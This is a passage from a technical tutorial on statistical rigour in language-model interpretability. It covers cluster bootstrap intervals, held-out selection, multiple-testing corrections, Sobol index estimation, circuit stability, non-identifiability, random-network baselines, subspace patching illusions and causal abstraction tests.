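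Researchers often generate prompts by filling names into a few templates, and prompts from one template tend to have similar effects. They then contain less information than the same number of independent prompts. With $m$ prompts per template and a correlation of $\rho$ between effects from the same template, the standard error becomes

$$SE_{cluster} = SE \times \sqrt{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

If the 500 prompts come from 100 templates of 5, with a correlation of 0.5 between prompts from the same template, the standard error rises by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$ to 0.155. The interval widens to 0.10 to 0.70, the same as for about 167 independent prompts. An experimenter who ignored the templates would report a "95%" interval that contains the true average only 74% of the time.

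The cluster bootstrap gives a suitable interval without requiring an estimate of the correlation:

1. Group the effects by template.
2. Draw 100 templates at random with replacement. Each time a template comes up, include all five of its effects.
3. Calculate the mean of the resulting 500 effects.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these means as the ends of the interval.

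The number of templates limits the precision. Even with unlimited prompts from the same 100 templates, the standard error would fall only from 0.155 to 0.141. With ten templates or fewer, the bootstrap interval is usually too narrow, because so few templates give a poor estimate of the variation between templates.

Data points that share anything can form a cluster. Aamir and Bin Adil resampled questions, because each question appears with several objections. Guo and colleagues resampled 141 pairs individually in their experiment on donors that share a subject or a relation, but those pairs involve only 47 subjects, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

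### Modules chosen for their high scores

The module with the highest estimated effect in a sweep usually has a smaller true effect than its estimate, because a module is more likely to rank first when its error is positive. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any effect on average, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard error of 0.089. The highest of the 144 estimates will be about 0.24 on average. The ordinary 95% interval around it, 0.06 to 0.41, would wrongly exclude zero.

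Selecting the modules on one set of prompts and estimating their effects on another keeps the selection from biasing the intervals. The split should keep all the prompts from each template together, or some of the chance variation that affected the selection will also affect the estimates. If each set has half of the prompts, the intervals are about 1.4 times as wide as they would be with all the prompts.

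The same rule applies to directions in activation space. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, derived a direction for high or low confidence from one set of questions. They then added it to a model's activations on other questions to test whether this changed how often the model declined to answer.

Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction in a model's activations that predicts when it will give up a correct answer, then tested the effect of removing that direction on held-out questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing it lowered the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction narrowly passed their threshold for prediction, but removing it changed the rate by +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8), an interval that includes zero. Without the held-out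 test, both directions might have looked like causes.

### Testing many modules at once

Measuring effects on held-out prompts corrects their size, but a researcher who tests 144 attention heads could still get a false positive on any of them. If none of the heads had an average effect, about seven would still appear to have one at the usual 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 144 heads, this replaces the 1.96 in the interval with 3.58. In the running example, the interval becomes 0.08 to 0.72 if the prompts are independent, and −0.15 to 0.95 if they come from 100 templates. The corrected interval excludes zero only if the prompts are independent.

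Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the effects of different heads rise and fall together. A permutation test takes this into account:

1. For each head, divide the mean effect by its standard error.
2. For each template, toss a coin. On tails, reverse the signs of all its effects, for every head at once.
3. Recalculate the ratios and record the largest absolute value among all the heads.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times. A head passes if the absolute value of its original ratio exceeds the 95th percentile of these maxima.

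The test assumes that if there is no real average effect, a template's effect is as likely to be −1 as +1, and likewise for any other size. When a screen only has to produce a shortlist, it is often enough to limit the expected proportion of false positives on the list (the false discovery rate), which is less strict.

Aamir and Bin Adil used a permutation test of this kind when searching up to 1,920 heads for ones that predict the model's response. They repeatedly shuffled the outcome labels within each question and recorded the best score among all heads each time. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best of 336 heads scored 0.677, where guessing gives 0.5. This was just below the 0.678 threshold from the shuffled data, so the test did not distinguish it from chance. In seven of the eight models, the best head scored higher than the best layer of the residual stream, which Aamir and Bin Adil attribute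 to choosing among hundreds of heads instead of about thirty layers.

They had also planned to require each head to exceed the mean of its own shuffled scores by two standard deviations, but this common shortcut failed. On Qwen2.5-7B, the shuffled scores had such long tails that this threshold was 0.924 for the best head, above the 0.821 needed to beat the best of all 784 heads. The head scored 0.840, so it failed what should have been the easier test but passed the harder one. Percentiles of the shuffled scores avoid this problem because they don't assume a normal distribution.

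### Comparing two modules

The confidence intervals for two modules' effects can overlap even when the interval for the difference between them excludes zero. Suppose two heads have mean effects of 0.4 and 0.3 on the same 500 prompts, each with a standard deviation of 2. Their intervals are 0.22 to 0.58 and 0.12 to 0.48. If the two effects have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.04 and an interval of 0.02 to 0.18.

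The bootstrap can express this as a probability. For each resample, one calculates both means from the same prompts and records which is higher. In the example, the first head has the higher mean in about 99% of resamples, whereas the figure would be 79% if the effects were uncorrelated. Guo and colleagues calculate such probabilities for pairs of blocks.

This figure shows how often the order recurs in resampled data. The two heads were picked because they ranked highest, and the figure doesn't correct for that selection, so the comparison should also use held-out prompts.

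### Intervals for Sobol indices

The numerator and denominator of a Sobol index come from the same runs. A sample with unusually extreme outputs tends to raise both, so part of the error cancels in the ratio. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole rows of the design, keeping row $j$'s outputs from $P$, $Q$ and every $P^{(i)}$ together each time the row is drawn, and then recalculate both the numerator and the denominator from the resampled rows.

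In the earlier four-row example, the estimated total index of B was 0.375. Resampling rows 1, 1, 3 and 4 and recomputing both the numerator and the variance gives 0.41. Keeping the original variance would give 0.56, which exaggerates how much the estimate varies. Guo and colleagues likewise keep each prompt's clean, swapped and zeroed outputs together when they resample, so their interval for the difference between the swap and zero scores accounts for both scores using the same prompts and variance.

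For first-order indices, there is also a formula that needs no resampling. Janon, Klein and colleagues (2013), in *Asymptotic normality and efficiency of two Sobol index estimators*, consider pairs of runs that share one factor and differ randomly in all the others, such as $Y = f(Q_j)$ and $Y' = f(P^{(i)}_j)$. The first-order index is the covariance of $Y$ and $Y'$ divided by the variance of $Y$. The better of their two estimators uses both sets of runs to calculate the mean and the variance. As the number of rows $N$ grows, its error approaches a normal distribution with standard error $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where

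$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\,(Y - \mu)(Y' - \mu) - \tfrac{S}{2}\big[(Y - \mu)^2 + (Y' - \mu)^2\big]\,\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)^2}$$

and $\mu$ is the mean output and $S$ the index. In practice, one replaces these quantities with their estimates. Janon and colleagues prove that, in large samples, no other well-behaved estimator based only on these pairs is more precise.

For $Y = A + BC$, where each factor is 1 or −1, $\sigma^2$ is 0.375 for A and 1 for B. With 32 rows, a typical interval is 0.29 to 0.71 for A, whose index is 0.5, and −0.35 to 0.35 for B, whose index is 0. A design large enough to rank modules may therefore be too small to estimate each index precisely.

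The bootstrap assumes that the rows of the sample are independent, but the rows of a quasi-random sequence depend on each other. Resampling them destroys their even spacing, so the interval no longer describes the error of the actual design and is usually too wide. The standard error can instead be calculated by repeating the whole design with, say, ten independently randomised sequences and comparing the ten estimates.

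### Small and negative indices

In the example, B's first-order index is zero and the estimates spread around it, so about half are negative. Negative estimates result from noise, but replacing them with zero before averaging over prompts would bias the average upwards, because the positive errors would remain.

*Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices* (Owen, 2012) explains why small first-order indices can be especially hard to estimate. The original formula multiplies the outputs of paired runs, averages the products and subtracts the squared mean output. One test function has a mean output of 27, so the squared mean is 729, but the variance due to the first factor is only 0.0675. An error of 0.01% in the squared mean is therefore about as large as that variance. In an earlier experiment that Owen cites, the formula returned 2.24 times the true value even with 256,000 samples.

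Subtracting an approximate mean from every output before multiplying helps a great deal. Owen's own estimator uses a third random matrix, $R$, and multiplies two differences:

$$\big(f(Q_j) - f(Q^{(i)}_j)\big)\big(f(P^{(i)}_j) - f(P_j)\big)$$

where $Q^{(i)}$ is $Q$ with column $i$ taken from $R$. If factor $i$ hardly matters, both differences are close to zero, so their product contains little noise. For the small index above, this was 4,256 times as efficient as Saltelli's formula, even after allowing for the extra runs. On a second function, it was about 5.5 times as efficient for indices near 0.01 but less efficient for indices of 0.165. It is therefore most useful for modules that appear unimportant.

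Jansen's estimate of a total index can't be negative, and its bootstrap interval will usually exclude zero for any module that changes the output even slightly. An interval that excludes zero is therefore not evidence that the module matters. The experimenter should choose in advance the smallest total index that would matter, such as 0.01, and compare the interval with that.

For indices estimated by sorting existing runs into a fixed number of bins, Portone and colleagues prove that the estimate of a nonzero index has a roughly normal error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. For an index of exactly zero, the error is not normal and shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so the usual confidence interval does not apply. They therefore discard small indices using a rule of thumb based on the negative estimates. The rule assumes that the errors are fairly symmetric, which takes more runs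 when the output is very skewed. In their tests, 1,000 runs were enough for an output with a skewness of 6.3, but an output with a skewness of 63 needed 100,000.

### Checking an interval's coverage

An interval's coverage is how often it contains the true value. One can measure it by running the whole procedure on a function whose indices are known. Janon and colleagues used the Ishigami function, a standard test case:

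$$f = \sin X_1 + 7 \sin^2 X_2 + 0.1\, X_3^4 \sin X_1$$

With all three inputs uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the first-order indices are 0.3139, 0.4424 and 0. The check has four steps:

1. Replace the network in the code with the test function.
2. Run the design with the number of rows planned for the real experiment, and calculate the intervals.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random numbers.
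4. Count how often each interval contains the known index. For a correct 95% interval, the result should be between about 93.6% and 96.4%.

In tests by Janon and colleagues on the Ishigami function, coverage approached 95% as the sample grew. But that function has only three inputs, and an interval that works on it may fail with 144 gates. The function $Y = A + BC$ with 141 additional inputs that have no effect would be a closer test, because it has 144 inputs and its Sobol indices are also known.

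Janon and colleagues then tested the effect of approximating the function. They fitted a fast substitute to a small number of exact values and estimated the indices by running it thousands of times. The last three columns give the coverage for each input, from 100 repetitions.

| Exact values used for fitting | Runs of the substitute | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 3,000 | 10% | 0% | 70% |
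| 77 | 20,000 | 28% | 10% | 59% |
| 210 | 20,000 | 93% | 85% | 95% |
| 293 | 4,000 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A poor substitute gives narrow intervals around the wrong value, and running it more often only makes them narrower. Gradient scores have the same problem. In the earlier example of a saturated attention head, the gradient estimate was 0.03 and the true effect was 0.995. If every prompt were like that one, averaging over 10,000 of them would give a very narrow interval around 0.03. Indices estimated from existing runs also have this problem when the bins are too wide.

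### How much circuits change when the data change

Méloux and colleagues treat the search for a circuit as statistical estimation. A typical search scores every connection on each prompt, averages the scores over a dataset and keeps the connections with the highest averages. The team measured the variation at each stage, using three tasks (indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, and naming a year later than a given one) and three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version).

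They first calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. For gradient scores, it was often larger than the mean. They conclude that gradient methods add noise to effects that already vary a lot. However, the gradient scores generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects. Their relative spread was larger because their means were smaller by an even greater factor, which could also happen if gradients systematically underestimate the effects.

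The average can be reliable even when scores vary widely across prompts. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. The circuit can still be unstable, because many of the thousands of connections may have scores within a few percent of each other, so small errors can change which ones fall above the cutoff.

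Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each model and task, and used integrated gradients to search for a circuit in each dataset. They compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14.

| Model | Later year | Indirect object | Subject–verb |
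|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

Méloux and colleagues also generated new datasets for the same tasks, and the overlap rose to 0.790. With paraphrased prompts it was 0.799. This is surprising, because a bootstrap sample is meant to imitate a new sample of the same size. For indirect objects on Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits from bootstrap samples gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for those from new datasets. The two experiments therefore probably differed in more than the resampling, perhaps in the size of the datasets or circuits, and circuits may change less with fresh data than the overlap of 0.561 suggests.

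The choice of method mattered even more. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of gradient method, averaging rule and replacement value, and compared each circuit with the most central of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.086 for the task about years and 0.071 for indirect objects. The task about years is better evidence, because most of its circuits disagreed with the full model on only about 20% of prompts. The circuits for indirect objects had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between them are less worrying.

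They also changed the contrasting input in GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token vectors, at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between them varied most at about 0.2. As they acknowledge, each amplitude defines a different quantity to estimate, so this part of the variation isn't estimation error.

Some connections were much more stable than others. Across 330 circuits for the task about years, found in GPT-2 small with many different settings, only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections appeared. The most common one was in 92% of the circuits, and three others were in more than 80%. Reporting how often each connection appears is therefore more informative than reporting a single circuit or overlap score.

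Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of the eight combinations in the table, subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, meets this threshold. They also recommend reporting how the circuit changes with the settings and the strength of the intervention.

They state several limits. They searched with only one family of gradient methods, although they expect similar problems wherever a method averages variable scores and then applies a cutoff. They calculated exact effects only for GPT-2 small and two of the tasks. The three tasks follow fairly simple rules, so results could differ for open-ended writing. The Jaccard index counts every connection equally, so it can't distinguish a change in the main connections from a change in minor ones. Unstable circuits don't prove that the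 data are compatible with several explanations, since some variation may come from small samples or approximation error.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A stable circuit may still be no better than any other part of the network of the same size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) develops statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. Of the six published circuits tested, those that researchers had deliberately built into a model matched the ideal closely, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. As Méloux and colleagues point out, the tests take a circuit as given, so they don't show whether other data would have produced the same one.

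A simple test against random circuits works as follows:

1. Choose the circuit on one set of prompts and keep another set for the test.
2. Draw 999 random circuits with the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the chosen one.
3. On the test prompts, measure how well each circuit preserves the model's behaviour.
4. Count the random circuits that do at least as well as the chosen one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value, and a small one is evidence that the chosen circuit is better than a random one.

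Outperforming random circuits is weak evidence if most of them fail only because they lack modules that the network generally needs. In GPT-2 small, for example, a random circuit without the first MLP block may produce nonsense on any task. A stricter comparison includes these modules in every random circuit and randomises only the rest.

For small circuits, one can test every alternative instead of a sample. Guo and colleagues compared their two top-ranked blocks with the average for random pairs, which doesn't show how many pairs do better than the chosen one. GPT-2 small's 24 blocks form only 276 pairs, so measuring them all would give the chosen pair's exact rank.

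## Why attribution scores do not reveal causal structure

An attribution score can be exact on every prompt without determining how a module connects to the others. Two small networks, each with an input X that is 0 or 1, illustrate this. In the chain, module A copies X, module B copies A, and the output is B. In the parallel network, A and B both copy X, and the output is their product.

When X is 0, every activation is already 0, so zeroing a module changes nothing in either network. When X is 1, the clean output is 1, and the usual measurements give these results:

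| Experiment on X = 1 | Chain | Parallel network |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of setting A to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of setting B to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of setting both to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching scores of A and B | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Total Sobol indices of A and B, recomputed activations | 0.57 and 0.57 | 0.57 and 0.57 |
| Effect of setting A to 0 with B clamped at 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the clamp distinguishes the networks. In the chain, A affects the output only through B, so holding B at 1 blocks the effect. In the parallel network, A multiplies B directly, so the output still falls to 0. More gated runs would not help, because with recomputed activations the output is the product of the two gates in both networks. (Gating with saved activations would work, since it also stops B from responding to A. A's index would then be 0 in the chain.)

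Denoising also separates these two networks, since restoring A to 1 when X is 0 raises the output only in the chain. But it raises the output equally in a third network, which outputs the larger of A and B. Noising and denoising together distinguish all three. However, they give the same results for the chain and its reverse, in which B copies X, A copies B and the output is A. In a real network, the order of the layers rules out one of those directions, but it doesn't show whether the later module responds to the earlier one.

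### What a single number leaves out

Two modules can have the same attribution score and carry different information. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that adds four numbers. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), one hidden unit holds 3 + 4 = 7, another holds 5 + 2 = 7, and the output is 14. Integrated gradients gives both units a score of 7. Geiger and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw in the method, since each unit does contribute 7, but the score doesn't show which inputs a unit combines. Swapping in one unit's activation from the input (1, 1, 6, 3) would show this. The output becomes 2 + 7 = 9 if the first unit is swapped and 7 + 9 = 16 if the second is.

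Variance shares also have no sign, so they don't show whether a module raises or lowers the output. The order of the scores can mislead too, because self-repair can make backup modules outrank the ones they replace, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for the name movers.

A better attribution formula can't remove all of these limits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards in the field, cites impossibility results by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) showing that no attribution method meets certain intuitive requirements across broad classes of models.

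A reasonable requirement can limit what an attribution score shows. Many methods, including integrated gradients, require the scores to add up to the difference between the output at a baseline and the output at the actual input. For example, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ both rise from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, so any method that meets the requirement must give $x$ a score of 1 in both. But raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.88. The score doesn't show what a small increase would do, so finding out requires running the function again.

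### Effects along a chain

Measuring every connection separately doesn't solve the problem, because influence doesn't always pass along a chain. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder.

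Let $A$ be 1 if the boulder rolls and $D$ be 1 if the hiker ducks, with $D = A$. Survival is $S = 1 - A(1 - D)$. When the boulder rolls, setting $D$ to 0 lowers $S$ from 1 to 0, so ducking affects survival. Setting $A$ to 0 changes $D$ from 1 to 0, so the boulder affects ducking. But setting $A$ to 0 and recomputing $D$ leaves $S$ at 1, because the boulder both creates the danger and triggers the ducking that prevents harm.

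A circuit diagram with arrows from A to B and from B to the output doesn't establish that A affects the output. The philosopher and computer scientist Joseph Halpern gave two conditions that together are enough to establish it: each possible value of B can be produced by some value of A, and every path from A to the output goes through B. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* argues that single neurons and heads will rarely meet these conditions, because many modules jointly determine B and many paths bypass it. A whole residual vector is more likely to meet them, but it is much harder to interpret.

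A search for a circuit can miss features that only affect other features. In an earlier study, researchers looked for the features that help Pythia-70M, a small language model, continue numbered lists. They found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing leading into it, because their search ignored features that only affected other features. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* reports a second search, which used that feature's activation as the output measure. It found features for particular numbers in layer 0, for lists of numbers in layer 1 and for increasing lists in layer 2, which together suggest how the model recognises a sequence.

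The second search also found a feature that responds to citations containing a number. This feature may reflect the dataset more than the general mechanism, because the prompts contained many such citations. Dropping the requirement that a feature affect the final output brings in intermediate steps, but also details of this kind. The paper recommends reading each arrow as a claim about that one connection and checking the circuit on held-out data that differ from the original data in controlled ways.

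### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even a complete search with no measurement error may not narrow the possible explanations to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

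They first ran every circuit by itself, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation inputs. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value matched the neuron's activation. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that might hold their intermediate values. They scored each mapping by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps between inputs after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

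As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one superfluous connection count as different explanations. The perfect mappings for two different algorithms are more troubling, since they give incompatible accounts of what the network computes on the way to its answer. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these results come from tiny networks and simple tasks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

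Méloux and colleagues found in their 2026 study that resampling can change which circuit a search returns. But these explanations all fit the same data perfectly, so collecting more prompts would not help choose between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability, which means the evidence doesn't determine a unique answer. Its main remedy for redundant mechanisms is to test a wider range of interventions. If at least one explanation is exactly right, adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly.

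Whether an explanation must be unique depends on its purpose. An engineer who only needs to predict how an edit will change a model's answers can use any explanation that predicts correctly, but a researcher who claims that the model uses one algorithm rather than another has to rule the other out.

### Findings in random networks

A method may also produce an explanation when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis didn't correct for testing many locations at once.

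*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a similar example with BERT after replacing its trained weights with random ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of the random activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive, at the 5% level, and a probe predicted the sentiment with some success. Correcting for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to remove, probably because even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains.

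The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on networks with random weights and calculate a p-value, as when comparing a circuit with random circuits. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network.

An intervention that overwrites a head in a random network does change the output, so the effect is real, but it doesn't show that the head has learned a particular job, such as copying names. A fully random network is also a weak baseline for a task it can't perform at all. Randomising only one block, or using a partly trained version of the model, tests more specific alternatives. These comparisons can show that the method doesn't find the same explanation in every network, but they can't show that the explanation is unique.

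### Directions that matter only when patched

Researchers often patch a single direction $v$ in a module's activation instead of the whole vector, because a concept may correspond to a direction spread over many neurons. This works like clamping a feature, except that the new value is the donor activation's component along $v$.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that replacing a module's activation along a direction $v$ with its value from another prompt can change the output in the expected way even if the network doesn't use the module for the task. The direction $v$ can combine two others. The activation's component along the first differs between the prompts, but no later module uses it. The component along the second can change the output, but it is dormant, meaning it has the same value on both prompts.

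Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and the output is the second one. The original activation is (−1, 0) and the donor's is (1, 0), so the output is 0 on both prompts. Patching along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ replaces the original's component along $v$ with the donor's. The donor's component is larger by $\sqrt{2}$, so the patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1) and the output rises to 1. The prompts differed only in the first number, which has no effect on the output, but the patch also changed the second. Replacing the whole activation would have left the output at 0.

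Makelov and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to the indirect object identification (IOI) task. This method uses gradient descent to learn a direction along which swapping activations produces the output a hypothesis predicts. In one MLP layer, it found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. A similar search in the residual stream found a direction that further experiments confirmed the model does use. The method can therefore find directions the model uses, but a large effect on the output doesn't show that a given direction is one of them.

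The same problem may explain why researchers could alter a fact by making a small change to the weights of a layer that didn't appear to store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so the edit may work by activating a dormant direction.

Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. One of their arguments, as summarised in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, is that a direction found by distributed alignment search is still useful because it predicts and controls the model's behaviour. This is good support for the claim that the direction can control the output, but it doesn't establish that the direction carries the information in an ordinary run, which is what Makelov and colleagues question.

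One could also describe the module in the two-number example as containing two active directions whose effects cancel, because patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1), lowers the output to −1. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are equivalent. They find cancellation implausible in real models, because their results suggest it would have to occur in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating modules.

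Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when a change is small enough for the network to respond linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, the effects +1 and −1 cancel to 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation pushes the output in the opposite direction, so a larger effect is not evidence that the part isolates a concept more cleanly.

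They also showed that training encourages such results. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, they patched the last layer's output at the final token, where replacing the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. On film reviews, patching along a direction trained with cross-entropy, a standard loss that keeps rewarding larger effects, changed the output 3.0 times as much as replacing the whole vector did. This ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 across six small models. In fourteen models, changing only the objective, so that training aimed to match the effect of replacing the whole vector, brought the learned effect close to that target.

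Inside the network, directions trained with cross-entropy had larger effects than the whole activation at most of the places tested, including some where replacing the whole activation had no significant effect. This is a reason to report the whole module's effect alongside that of any learned direction. If the direction's effect is much larger, the experimenter should investigate what the rest of the activation does before claiming that the network normally uses that direction.

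### Alignment maps that do the computation

A direction is a simple way to connect an activation to a concept. A more flexible map can perform part of the computation itself.

Suppose a layer stores two inputs, $x$ and $y$, in separate units, and later layers compute their XOR. Under a natural map, the layer holds $x$ and $y$, but one could also claim that it already holds $x$ and the answer, $R$. The second map computes $R$ as the XOR of the two units. To set $R$ to 1 under this map, we set the second unit to 1 if $x$ is 0, and to 0 if $x$ is 1. The network outputs 1 in both cases.

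Both maps predict every swap correctly, but the first implies that the later layers compute the XOR, while the second implies that they only read out an answer already computed. Testing on held-out inputs wouldn't rule out the second map, because it works on all four possible inputs. Allowing only linear maps would rule it out, since XOR isn't a linear function of $x$ and $y$, but the conclusion would then depend on the assumption that the network stores its variables linearly.

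According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that searches for such alignments can produce explanations even for random networks. Linear maps may sometimes mislead too. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues' observation that a linear map can score higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map has learned some of the task.

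### Testing a structure directly

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test a claim about causal structure. The researcher writes a small causal model of how the network might reach its answers and matches each variable in the model to a place in the network. The model is an abstraction of the network if setting a variable in the model always gives the same answer as making the matching change in the network. Unlike an attribution score, the model predicts the result of every intervention on its variables, so many different experiments could show that it is wrong.

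Geiger and colleagues applied this to the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combine words such as "every", "no" and "not", and a known logical procedure solves the task by comparing short phrases and combining the results. A BERT model reached 88.5% accuracy on new examples, while an older kind of network reached 46.3%. Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether BERT had learned something like the logical procedure.

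For each intermediate step, such as comparing the two sentences' object phrases, they looked for a place in the network that might hold the result. They took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly, which gives a million ordered pairs, and swapped the activation at that place between the two members of each pair. They then searched for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. BERT had a substantial group for almost all the steps, and the older network's groups were much smaller.

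The swaps worked at only a few of the places tested, while a probe could decode the comparison of the object phrases from nearly all of them. But the procedure selects the best place and the most consistent group from the results, so some of the agreement could be chance. For comparison, Geiger and colleagues included a BERT model that was not trained on the task. Repeating the swaps on new sentences, at the place already chosen, would be a stricter test.

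Each group also had to include at least one swap that should change the answer, because a module that does nothing can match many predictions. If the small model predicts no change for 90% of swaps, overwriting such a module will appear to confirm the small model on 90% of them.

A high score for one hypothesis doesn't rule out a high score for another, so the most informative experiments are those for which rival hypotheses predict different results. The following procedure combines these precautions:

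1. Write down the hypothesis as a small causal model, along with at least one rival that would give the same attribution scores.
2. Find interventions for which the two predict different outputs. These often involve overwriting one module while clamping another.
3. Choose the kind of map allowed, and fit it on one set of inputs.
4. Run the interventions on held-out inputs that differ in a controlled way, such as new sentence templates.
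5. Count correct predictions only where the hypothesis predicts a change, and compare the result with the rival's and with the same search on randomised networks.

In GPT-2 small, clamping the name movers' queries should remove most of head 8.6's effect if the head works through those queries, and very little of it if the head adds directly to the logits.

### Which experiment each claim needs

The experiments below are the minimum needed to support each claim. All of them should use inputs that were not used to choose the modules.

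| Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Module A affects the output | Overwrite A, let everything downstream recompute, and report the replacement value |
| A supports the right answer | Measure the signed effect, not a variance share |
| A plays no part in the behaviour | Patch A in both directions, then again with suspected backups clamped or ablated |
| A affects B | Overwrite A and record B's activation |
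| A affects the output only through B | Overwrite A with B clamped at its clean value, which should leave no effect |
| A affects the output along the chain from A to B to the output | Change only what B receives from A, and record the output |
| A holds a particular variable | Swap A between inputs that differ in that variable, and compare the outputs with the predicted ones |
| The network normally uses this direction for a concept | Compare the direction's effect with the whole module's, and test what the rest of the activation does |
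| This circuit carries out the behaviour | Replace everything outside the circuit, then replace the circuit itself |
| This is the only such circuit | Search for other circuits that pass the same tests |
| The network uses one algorithm rather than another | Run joint interventions for which the two algorithms predict different outputs |
| The finding reflects what the network learned | Repeat the whole analysis on randomised or partly trained networks |
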